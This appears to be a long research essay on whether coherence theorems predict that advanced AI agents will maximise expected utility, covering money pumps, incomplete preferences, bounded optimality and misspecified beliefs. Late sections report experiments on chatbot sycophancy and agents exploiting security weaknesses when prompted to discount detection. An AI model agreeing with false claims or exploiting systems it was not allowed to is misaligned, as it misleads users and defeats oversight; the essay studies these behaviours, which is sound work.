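Much of the disagreement over coherence comes from confusing three kinds of claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are representation theorems. They prove that preferences have a certain structure exactly when a certain kind of numerical description fits them. They prove nothing about losing money or about what anyone ought to do.

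Money-pump arguments concern losses, but they need assumptions about which trades are offered and how the agent responds. This is the main complaint of *There are no coherence theorems*, which argues that no single theorem it examines shows that agents who do not maximise expected utility will follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness.

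Philosophers mostly use these arguments to defend the claim that a rational agent's preferences must satisfy the axioms, and even this claim is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up strengthens an electric shock by too little for him to notice and earns him $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back. It seems reasonable for him to accept each step and yet to prefer setting 0 to being in agony with $10 million, so his preferences go in a circle.

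A forecaster wants to know whether a trained agent will have preferences like his, and whether those preferences are reasonable doesn't matter for that. People who write about AI tend to replace "rational agents must satisfy the axioms" with "sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy them", which is a claim about what training and competition produce. Senior pointed out that Ricardo made a similar switch when discussing the tax on wages.

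The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the "as if" description is not the only one that fits an agent's choices. An observer could double all the commuter's probabilities, halve the result of every sum, and predict her mornings just as well. Either description works for predicting choices like those already seen. It is riskier to treat the numbers as a mechanism inside the agent and use that mechanism to predict what she would do in an untested situation.

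### What a forecast has to suppose

Someone who uses these results to predict behaviour, and not just to describe it, has to suppose at least the following:

- The outcomes are fixed in advance. The forecaster has decided what counts as the same outcome before seeing what the agent does.
- The agent's preferences are stable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, and *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* notes that no coherence theorem obliges an agent to keep the same utility function over time. The traveller may simply have changed its mind in San Jose. (The essay does accept that a very capable system would have reason to protect its utility function.)
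- Its rankings are complete, so that it never faces two options it cannot compare.
- Calculation costs nothing, although *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* itself concedes that in complicated problems perfect coherence is usually too expensive to compute.
- The agent foresees the later trades and takes them into account.
- Somebody, or something, offers the trades.

If the traveller does not know what offers are coming, its loss may show only ignorance, and its preferences may be fine. Suppose instead that it knows it will get exactly three offers, one for each leg of the trip, and reasons backwards from the last. Once in Berkeley it would pay to return to San Francisco, so going on to Berkeley means ending up in San Francisco. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it will refuse the second ride. It therefore pays $50 for the first ride and stays in San Jose, which is a trade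 it was happy to make. The pump fails even though the traveller's preferences are still circular. The simple pump that most people have in mind works only on agents that don't look ahead, though philosophers have designed more elaborate ones for agents that do.

The need for someone to offer the trades is less of a restriction, because an agent can lose in the same way through ordinary choices, without a swindler. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one life, and a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If he paid for the transplant and turned down the machine, he could have saved two more people and spent $900,000 less. But how much an agent loses this way depends on how often such choices arise and what is at stake in them, which the theorems don't specify.

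### Utility functions that fit anything

The assumption about fixed outcomes causes the most trouble. Shah's objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. For any history of the world up to some moment, the creature's utility can be defined as 1 if it makes the twitch that it in fact makes after that history, and 0 if it does anything else. The creature then maximises its utility perfectly. Similarly, the traveller who spent $150 on taxis may have wanted a round trip, in which case the money wasn't wasted.

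This is a purer form of Cliffe Leslie's complaint about the desire for wealth. If "maximises expected utility" fits every possible behaviour, it doesn't help us predict what an agent will do, including whether it will gather resources or resist being switched off.

AI Impacts replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can excuse its behaviour. In its example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is useless in the mornings. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence, but if the program actually has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then both the program and its makers have a reason to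 fix the inconsistency.

I find this reply persuasive for an agent that has such preferences.

The coherence argument is weaker for a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, and AI Impacts grants that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to it. AI Impacts also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, which makes that pressure, in Mill's terms, a tendency of unknown intensity.

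The other way to restore content is to limit what the utility function may depend on. One proposal is to let it depend only on the state of the world at each instant, and not on how the world got there. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* argues that this rules out ordinary goals, such as playing a whole song, or writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years. It also argues that the proposal rules out too little, because the traveller is older and remembers the taxi rides, and so never returns to quite the same state. The forecaster therefore also has to say which differences between states don't count. The essay's author later lost confidence in the definitions he used there, but stood by the general argument.

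*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a tighter restriction, under which the agent cares only about the state at some final time. The agent also always knows what state it is in and exactly what each action will lead to. Suppose its policy is always to stay put, even though it could go anywhere. Staying in state A when it could move to B implies that A is at least as good as B, and staying in B when it could move to A implies the reverse. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if the agent doesn't care where it ends up. If we could also give rewards along the way, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding each action the policy prescribes.

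Suppose the traveller cares only about which city it is in on Friday night and how much money it has then, with more money always better. On its last move, it would pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose if it had $150, from San Jose to Berkeley if it had $100, and from Berkeley to San Francisco if it had $50. Together, these choices imply that San Francisco with nothing is at least as good as San Francisco with $150, which contradicts the assumption about money. No utility function of the permitted kind fits these choices.

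An observer needs to see what the agent does from all three starting points to reach that conclusion. One trip won't show this, but a researcher could start a language model from each in turn. The observer also needs a reason to think that the agent cares about where it is and how much money it has on Friday, and not about the ride. The theorem assumes this, and Mill would have wanted the assumption stated at the start. Evidence for it has to come from how the agent was built or how it behaves elsewhere.

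The toy theorem assumes no uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent cannot tell exactly which state it is in. The result still holds approximately if the agent makes small errors. If each of the traveller's three choices falls short of the best available by no more than some amount ε, then $150 is worth no more than 3ε to the traveller. So either the traveller cares less about money than the observer supposed, or at least one choice was a mistake that fell short of the best available by at least a third of the value it places on $150.

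## From the theorems to a prediction about trained agents

Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, reduces the case for expecting coherent AI to three steps:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will act as if they maximised expected utility.

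In the discussion below the essay, a critic objected that nobody believes so strong a claim, since a very powerful AI might break the axioms over one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that breaks the axioms would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. But if the first step makes only this weaker claim, the second step has to cover every possible situation too, including those the agent will never meet. An agent that avoids losses only in situations where they are likely to arise will look coherent in those situations but may be incoherent in all others.

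### Options the agent cannot rank

Thornley's counterexample to the first step is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose it has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. We can test whether it is indifferent by slightly improving one option. If it were choosing between two pots of £10, adding £1 to either would make it prefer that pot. But if we add £1 to the egg, the agent may still prefer neither option, which would mean that it cannot rank the two and was not indifferent between them.

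Call the egg A and the album B. The agent prefers A to A minus £1, but it can't rank either of them against B. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A minus £1.

Training data can hide this difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data used to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two options and could not say that the two were incomparable.

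The agent can lose money in two trades. It starts with the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and £1, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg but has £1 less than if it had kept the egg from the start.

The agent's preferences allow both trades but require neither, whereas the traveller who went round in circles preferred every move he paid for. Thornley therefore gives the agent a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already declined. The agent declined A when it took the album. A minus £1 is worse than A, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing does not go against its preferences, since it never preferred A minus £1 to the album.

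Thornley also argues that the rule will never make the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the rule forbids option Y because the agent has declined X, which it prefers to Y, and the only alternative is Z, which it likes even less than Y. If its strict preferences are transitive, it also prefers X to Z. Both available options are then worse than X by the agent's own preferences, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X.

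This argument needs both transitivity and foresight. Imagine an agent that prefers the egg to a painting and the painting to the album, but cannot rank the egg against the album. Offered the egg or the album, it takes the album. It would then want to pay a penny to swap the album for the painting, and another penny to swap the painting for the egg, which it could have had for free. The rule forbids even the first swap, because the painting is worse than the egg it declined, so the agent has to keep the album even though it prefers the painting. If it had known about all the offers, it would have taken the egg at the start. Thornley admitted in the discussion that he had become less sure that forecasters can assume advanced AI will have such knowledge, and that this might be a reason to expect transitive preferences, but he did not withdraw his claim about completeness.

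Another commenter found a case where the rule leads to a bad choice. An agent turns down £5 in favour of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning £100, and the ticket loses. Somebody then offers it £4. Since £4 is worse than the £5 it declined, the rule requires it to refuse and end up with nothing. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing about uncertain outcomes since declining the earlier option.

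Other rules protect the agent less well. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, had suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it prefers to what it has. That defeats the dealer, but if the dealer plans to offer the album for the egg, and then the egg plus £1 for the album, the agent will refuse the first swap and never get the extra £1.

Sami Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows a suitable rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent looks ahead at the plans it finds acceptable and excludes any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. The rule extends one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality does not require complete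 preferences.

Johan Gustafsson has a money pump for completeness in which the agent's preferences compel every losing step. It relies on the principle that what is rational at one step depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson was writing about rationality. Thornley replies that using the argument to predict what AI systems will do requires assuming that their choices ignore the options they have passed up, which is false of any agent that follows his rule.

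### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he could supply the missing theorem himself. Whenever an agent could not rank two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He would rely on Wald's theorem for the rest of the proof. But an agent following Thornley's rule has a reason to object to the second trade, because it remembers giving up the egg.

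Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent powerful enough to steer the future that was neither coherent nor dominated. He compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which never loses anything it wants because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas his agent prefers A to A minus £1. Yudkowsky also pointed out that passing up free money is a dominated strategy too. This is a good objection to Wentworth's rule, but Petersen's proof answers it.

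Thornley has the stronger argument on the first step, because that step is a claim about all agents and one possible exception refutes it. Yudkowsky's challenge still matters for forecasting, because nobody in the discussion produced a powerful system that behaves like Thornley's agent, and a proof that such agents are possible doesn't show that developers will build any. Some defenders fell back on the weaker claim that expected-utility maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so people trying to build the most powerful agent they can will probably end up with something close to one. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering that no coherence theorem supports.

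One commenter asked how much memory the rule needs, and whether the agent could put that memory to better use. An agent that makes one choice between two options every minute declines 525,600 options in a year, but it doesn't have to remember them all. Once it has declined the egg, it can forget that it declined the egg minus £1, because anything worse than the egg minus £1 is also worse than the egg. The list of declined options it remembers never has to be longer than the largest set of options that the agent cannot rank against one another.

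An agent with complete preferences doesn't need a record of its past choices. A language-model agent usually keeps this record in the text it is working from. If its operator clears that text between the dealer's two offers, the agent can't apply the rule and may pay the £1. The correction for incomplete preferences therefore depends on how the operator has set up the agent's memory.

Others objected that decision theory is about what agents do, not how they work inside. If the agent keeps the album because it once gave up the egg, an onlooker sees it choose the album over the egg minus £1, as if it preferred the album. After enough such choices, it may look exactly like a maximiser. Thornley conceded that a wide enough variety of past decisions would force the agent to act as if its preferences were complete, but said this might take a very long time or never happen. After declining the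 egg, for example, the agent can still choose either the album or the egg plus £1.

Petersen puts a limit on the process. Suppose the agent can rank any two deals involving the egg, and any two involving the album, but can never rank an egg deal against an album deal. It will then remain free to choose either the best egg deal or the best album deal, however many choices it has faced and even if new options keep appearing. Wentworth objected that *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* counts a choice as free because several plans were acceptable at the start, although the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete once it has picked one. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. When the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer from this that it prefers hay.

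Which of them is right depends on what the forecaster can observe. In a single run, some utility function fits the agent's behaviour. But suppose a researcher starts a thousand fresh copies of the agent for each pair of options. About half choose the egg over the album, about half choose the egg minus £1 over the album, and all choose the egg over the egg minus £1. If an even split means equal value, no single utility function fits all three results. One commenter suggested that such an agent could be described as picking a utility function at random before it starts and then keeping to it, and Thornley thought this roughly right.

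That description suggests allowing for incomplete preferences by keeping only the forecasts that hold under every utility function the agent might draw. If utility rises with money under all of these functions, the forecaster can predict that the agent won't give money away for nothing, but not whether it will choose the egg or the album. The researcher can also measure the gap by adding money to the egg until every copy takes it. If that happens at £400, forecasts about this pair become reliable above £400, though for some pairs there may be no sum large enough. The £400 figure can't be derived from the theorems, just as Mill couldn't derive the strength of homesickness from the theory of wealth-seeking.

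### Preferences at one moment

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* raises a different objection, which applies even to agents that can rank everything. The axioms constrain preferences at a single moment, but a forecast about AI concerns an agent's observable behaviour over days or months. Someone who has just won $1 million may care much less about a second prize without being incoherent. An agent that remembers its earlier choices also never faces quite the same choice twice.

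Researchers can avoid part of this problem with language models by starting many copies from exactly the same text and offering each copy a different choice, which comes close to observing preferences at one moment. But an agent that works for a week is a single copy whose text changes at every step. It may prefer the egg on Monday and the album on Thursday, and satisfy all four axioms on both days. If a dealer sells it the egg for the album plus £1 on Monday, then reverses the trade for another £1 on Thursday, the agent ends up with the album and £2 less. A prediction about such an agent therefore needs a separate allowance for drifting preferences, and researchers can't work out how large it should be by testing coherence at one moment.

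Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask how "goal-directed" an agent seems, which is openly a matter of judgement. That goes further than his argument requires. A forecaster can say in advance which outcomes count as the same and how long the preferences have to last, then check whether the agent behaves as predicted. Ngo is right, though, that neither choice follows from the theorems.

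### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, in an essay for AI Impacts, argues more modestly that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She describes three ways this could happen. An incoherent agent may have reason to reform its own preferences. People may have reason to make the agents they produce more coherent, and selection processes may have the same effect. And coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

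Grace uses two couples sitting in parked cars to explain how two agents can behave identically and yet be under different pressure. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Grace expects conflicting preferences inside an AI system to get resolved in a similar way, and the system to waste less effort afterwards. Until then, the system is like a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans and spends much of its time undoing what it has just done.

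One of Grace's examples is less secure than the others. A creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and she expects pressure towards coherence to leave it valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones. But this looks like one of Thornley's gaps. The creature might sell a red ball for eleven blue balls and later buy it back for fourteen, losing three. If it follows his rule, it will refuse to buy the ball back, because that would leave it worse off than if it had never sold. It then avoids the loss and keeps its range of ten to fifteen. So the pressure Grace describes is pressure to avoid losses, and becoming a maximiser is only one way to do that.

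Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent would still want to complete its preferences. They imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto exchanging it for another. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that each will give up his veto with a certain probability. If they choose the probabilities well, they will have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

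The bargain helps because John and David judge each exchange on its own. If they knew an offer of pepperoni would follow the anchovy, they could accept both exchanges without changing their preferences. But if they never look ahead, they won't notice what they are missing and will have no reason to bargain. A designer who looks ahead on their behalf could still rewrite their preferences, which is Grace's second route. Whether training does anything like this is a separate question.

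Is Grace's pressure a tendency in Mill's sense, one that keeps acting even when other causes outweigh it? *Inexactness in Economic Theory* (Hausman, 2023) adds the condition that we must be able to combine a tendency's contribution with those of other causes. Forces meet this condition, but water poured over salt does not, because its effect depends on which other chemicals are present.

Competition comes closest to passing this test. Suppose a trading agent earns £1,000 a day and loses £3 of it in circular trades. It will probably thrive, but it ends each day £3 poorer than it would have without those trades, and that loss is a disadvantage however well the rest of its business goes.

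The route through designers works less like a force, because below some threshold the incentive has no effect on the agent's preferences. If a fault would take an engineer a week to repair, a company may tolerate a loss of £3 a day indefinitely but repair the fault promptly if it loses £3,000 a day. Self-reform has a different kind of threshold. Grace says that it requires some machinery for noticing incoherence, caring about it and making changes, and an agent without that machinery won't reform itself even slowly.

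So the loss from incoherence behaves like one of Mill's tendencies wherever agents meet choices that expose the incoherence, but the change in preferences that Grace expects to follow often does not behave like one. She herself notes that an incentive towards something, other things being equal, does not mean it will happen, and that hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure have not made humans coherent.

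### Four meanings of "advanced agents are coherent"

Economists know that people's preferences are not always transitive, but they still use theories that assume transitivity. Hausman distinguishes four ways to understand an inexact law of this sort. Each way gives "advanced agents are coherent" a different meaning, and different evidence would refute each of the resulting claims.

The prediction could be that advanced agents choose coherently most of the time. To test it, a researcher has to say which agents and which choices count. Hausman knows of no measurements of how often people choose intransitively, but this is easy to count in language models. The counts are easy to misread, because an agent that tosses a coin for each pair among three options will produce a circle in only two of the eight possible patterns, and so will look transitive 75 per cent of the time. A claim that advanced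 agents are transitive in 95 per cent of such tests would fail if the figure turned out to be 80 per cent, even though that sounds high.

A second possibility is that advanced agents are approximately coherent, meaning that each choice falls short of the best available by no more than some small margin. If the margin is 1 per cent of a £10,000 budget, a single £150 mistake refutes the claim, however rare such mistakes are. Hausman doubts that this reading suits economics, since firms do not always come close to maximising profit. Applying it to an AI system also requires the researcher to know what the agent values, since otherwise they cannot tell how far a choice fell short.

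Yudkowsky's statement of the argument, which Ngo quotes, fits Hausman's third reading, the law with a ceteris paribus clause ("other things being equal"). Yudkowsky expects sufficiently strong and general optimisation to remove violations of coherence that are "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable". Other things being equal, we should then be unable to predict any particular violation. This is a better claim than the three-step argument because we can tell what would count against it. If a researcher predicts that a certain model will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it does, the claim has failed for that model.

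A defender could reply that the model's optimisation was not strong enough. On Hausman's account, a ceteris paribus clause like this has to pick out a real condition, and can't just mean that agents are coherent except when they are not. One could instead state the scope of the law separately, but he warns that people may then respond to a failed prediction only by shrinking the scope, rather than revising the law. Yudkowsky's claim needs a measure of "strong enough" that doesn't depend on coherence, such as a score on unrelated tasks, and testers have to set the threshold before running the test.

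Grace's claim fits the fourth reading, on which coherence is a tendency, so one incoherent agent does not refute it, just as a rising balloon does not refute gravity. A researcher could test the route through self-reform by offering an agent circular trades that cost it a penny, then £1, then £100 a circuit, with everything else unchanged. If the agent completes 20 per cent of the circuits at the first price, 12 per cent at the second and 3 per cent at the third, there is real pressure towards coherence, although the agent is still incoherent. If it completes 20 per cent at every price, there is no sign that it responds to the cost. Testing the other two routes would require comparing successive versions of an agent, or agents that compete with one another.

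Hausman thinks the difference between the last two readings is slight, and his own account draws on both. Calling something a tendency adds, at least implicitly, a principle for combining its effect with the effects of other causes. Mill assumed that economic causes combine as forces do, and Hausman sees no justification for this except that the resulting predictions turn out to be correct. Someone who says that advanced agents tend to be coherent has not yet said how that tendency combines with the other causes of their behavior.

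## Corrections for limited computation, mistaken beliefs and the odds of being exploited

Decision theory can itself include some of those other causes, much as a theory of wealth-seeking can include a weaver's claim to poor relief. In 1967, Leonard Savage considered one of them, the time and effort that thinking takes. To comply fully with expected-utility theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π has to work out the digit, because it follows from things she already knows. Savage asked whether the theory could make an allowance for the effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Lipman (1991) takes up his question in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

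### The cost of thinking

Suppose the prize for naming the digit is £10. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth £1. Computing the digit makes the £10 certain, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than £9. This calculation subtracts the cost of thinking from expected utility, an approach cognitive scientists call resource-rational analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as including the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) calls it optimality under constraints.

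An apparent blunder can look sensible once we count the time and effort needed to avoid it. In an example from *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a traveller books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She may pay $149 when an identical room further down the list costs $100. If reading the rest of the list would have taken an hour that she values at $60, she did well to stop, even though her choice looks dominated.

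She also had to decide how long to look, which takes thought too. The same paper illustrates the problem with retirement savings. Before you decide how much to save, you have to decide how to work that out, and before that, how to choose a method. If you can't be sure of saving the right amount, there is little reason to assume that you will pick the best method.

Lipman answers that the economist should keep adding levels, beyond every finite number if necessary, until another level would change nothing. He proves that such a point exists. The finished model contains all the agent's options, including every way of thinking harder, and how good each one looks to the agent. The agent takes the option that looks best and doesn't have to work through the levels itself. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that each level takes more computation to solve than the last and soon brings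 little benefit, so the finished model may have little to do with the problem a real agent faces.

### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that scores best on average in the situations it is likely to meet:

l* = argmax Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

Here l is a program, M is the machine and p(E) is the probability of environment E. V is the score the program earns on that machine in that environment. The argmax is the program with the highest total among those M can run. Time a program spends deciding what to compute delays its action, so the score already includes the effect of that delay.

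Chess shows how bounded optimality differs from correcting each decision separately for the time spent thinking. Under the one-decision standard, the ideal player always examines exactly the lines of play that lead to the best move it could find in the time it has. But working out which lines those are may take longer than the game. A bounded-optimal player chooses lines by the best method its computer can run, and sometimes examines the wrong ones.

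Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads addresses and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading routines, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second routine is the most accurate, but it finishes in time for only 30 percent of letters, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second routine finishes in time for half of them and averages 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. The best program therefore makes mistakes that the most accurate routine would have avoided. On a machine twice as fast, the most accurate routine becomes the best choice and averages about 0.46.

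This is a good allowance because an engineer could work it out from the running times, the quality of each routine and the pattern of arrivals before watching the machine sort any letters. It also predicts fewer mistakes on faster machines.

The regress matters less for a trained agent, because training supplies the program, including its habits about how long to think. But the forecaster then has to assume that training found the best program or one close to it. Russell and Subramanian point out that a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these is the best at tournament chess, but they don't know which. They also treat the utility function as the designer's statement of the problem, which need not appear anywhere in the agent.

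In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure how close trained agents come to the best division of a limited budget. They gave each model sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget of tokens or tool actions for the whole set. The budget was 20 or 80 percent of what the model used without a limit. They also ran each problem on its own at several budget levels, five times each, to see how the chance of success rose with the budget. They used these results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget.

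Without tools and on the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 programming problems out of six. The best division of that budget would have given 3.12, so a forecast that allowed only for limited computation would have been more than double the actual result. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool use, the best division beat the model's own in 71 and tied with it in one.

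These gaps overstate the models' failings. Wang and colleagues calculated the best division of effort with hindsight, whereas the models had to guess which problems would benefit from more. Each level also had only five runs, so choosing the highest success rates partly selects for luck.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids both problems. It forced three models to take one step on every problem before taking a second on any. On programming, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. The rule used no hidden information, so none of the three had been running the best program available to it. But the rule cut Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48, so even the direction of this correction depends on the subject.

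### How often someone exploits the flaw

The formula for bounded optimality also includes the probability of each environment. For money pumps, that means how often someone exploits the agent's flaw.

Suppose a flaw in an agent's preferences costs its owner £5 each time someone exploits it, which happens once in 1,000 decisions. Preventing it takes an extra check that costs £0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions, the owner would lose £5,000 by keeping the flaw and spend £10,000 on preventing it. If someone exploits the flaw once in ten decisions, keeping it costs £500,000, while the check still costs £10,000. The two costs are equal at one exploitation in 500 decisions. The check saves money when the rate of exploitation times the loss per exploitation is greater than the cost of the check per decision.

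The forecaster therefore has to measure the rate of exploitation, the loss and the cost of the check before looking at whether the agent has the flaw. The loss is probably the easiest to measure. The cost of the check depends on how selectively the agent can apply it. If all the exploitation happens in a recognisable 1 percent of decisions, such as trades with strangers, checking only that 1 percent costs £0.0001 per decision, averaged over all decisions, and is worthwhile even at the lower rate. We should then expect the agent to be coherent when trading with strangers and careless elsewhere.

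The rate is the hardest to measure, because it can change once people learn about the flaw. If finding the flaw costs £2,000 and each use earns £5, a swindler needs 400 uses to break even. One agent that makes a few trades a day is hardly worth targeting, but a swindler could exploit the same flaw in ten thousand copies of the model. A rate measured in a small trial may therefore be far too low for a large deployment.

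The calculation shows whether removing a flaw would save money overall, but whether anyone removes it also depends on who gains. If users bear the £5 losses and the developer pays for the check, the developer may leave the flaw in place at rates well above one in 500.

### Coherent agents with mistaken beliefs

Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone may still satisfy every coherence axiom, since none of them requires the map to be right.

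More evidence would correct many mistakes of this kind, but it can't help an agent whose possible beliefs do not include the truth. For example, an agent might consider only two possibilities, that a coin lands heads 50 percent of the time or 60 percent. If the coin actually lands heads 80 percent of the time, the agent will grow surer that the answer is 60 the longer it watches.

Statisticians call such an agent's set of models misspecified. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) define this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The set is misspecified if, for some action, even its best model has a divergence above zero. In the coin example, the divergence is about 0.09 per toss for the 60 percent model and 0.19 for the 50 percent model, so the agent settles on 60 percent.

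Their main application is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward 70 percent of the time when it agrees with a false statement and 80 percent of the time when it corrects one. An agent that knew this would always correct false statements. But their agent can only consider worlds in which the two chances add up to 100 percent. If it starts by agreeing, it sees a reward 70 percent of the time, infers that correcting would earn one only 30 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. If it had started by correcting, it would have kept doing that instead.

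If the true chances of reward are 30 percent for agreeing and 40 percent for correcting, the agent never settles. When it agrees, it concludes that correcting must be rewarded 70 percent of the time and switches. When it corrects, it concludes that agreeing must be rewarded 60 percent of the time and switches back. It reliably ends up honest only if correcting is rewarded more than half the time and agreeing less than half. Yet at every step it maximises expected utility given what it believes.

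Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Users made false statements, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between agreeing and correcting them. Each choice had its own chance of scoring 1 rather than 0, and the researchers varied the two chances over a ten-by-ten grid. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see its last ten results. The models mostly corrected users when only correcting scored 1 more than half the time, and mostly agreed when only agreeing did. Their behaviour varied widely when both choices usually scored 1, and they switched between choices most often when both usually scored 0.

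I don't think these results rule out the standard account, in which agents know the true chances, although *Epistemic Traps* presents them as doing so. In the two regions where only one action is rewarded often, a well-informed agent would make the same choices. Where both are rewarded often, agreeing is rewarded more in about half of the combinations and correcting in the other half, so well-informed agents' choices would vary across that region too. The switching counts against perfectly informed agents, but it has a simpler explanation than a false model of the world. An agent that repeats an action after a reward and changes after a failure will switch 70 percent of the time when both actions are rewarded 30 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time when both are rewarded 70 percent of the time.

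A better test would be to ask the models what they expect. On this theory, a model that has been rewarded for agreeing 70 percent of the time should predict that a correction will be rewarded 30 percent of the time. Researchers could also give copies of a model the same odds of reward but different histories, and see whether they settle on different answers.

The second experiment was a security game. Reporting a weakness earned 10 points. Exploiting it earned 100, or lost 100 if the system caught the agent, so exploiting has the higher expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. One group of agents exploited weaknesses nearly every time, even when the system was certain to catch them, while another group almost never did, even when there was no risk.

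These beliefs came from the prompts. The first group's prompts put the risk at less than 10 percent and described the agents as rarely changing their minds, "even after failures". The cautious group's prompts put the risk above 90 percent and also made safety the highest priority, which changes the agent's goal as well as its beliefs. The experiment shows that these models follow such instructions despite contrary evidence, but it provides little evidence about whether training gives agents beliefs that evidence can't change. The mathematics holds for any agent with the beliefs it assumes, but we still need to find out which agents have them.

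Behaviour alone won't show whether an agent's beliefs or its values explain a choice. A chatbot that agrees with everyone may expect a reward for it or may simply value agreement. But if the researcher already knows what the agent values, she can infer what it believes from the point at which its choice changes. Suppose an agent in the security game cares only about points, and she raises the payment for reporting until it stops exploiting. If it stops at 60 points, it must put the chance of being caught at 20 percent, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. She can then show it a run of failures and repeat the test to see whether its estimate changes.

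An agent could also be built to expect that all its models are wrong. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. An agent using such a set might put the chance of rain between 40 and 70 percent. If it judges every bet by the worst case, it will pay up to 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and won't sell one for less than 70p. To predict its bets, a forecaster needs to know the range and the agent's rule for using it, because no single probability explains both prices.

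### When the theory stops excluding anything

With these three allowances, a defender of coherence can explain almost any loss. Suppose an agent keeps paying £1 to trade in a circle. Perhaps noticing the circle would cost it more than £1 in computation, or such offers are too rare to be worth guarding against, or it believes that the last trade will turn out well. Lipman comes close to accepting this when he argues that we must assume an agent chooses what it perceives to be best, however inaccurate its perceptions, because we cannot hope to predict pure whim. But if we learn about the perceptions only from the choices, the assumption is consistent with any choice the agent makes.

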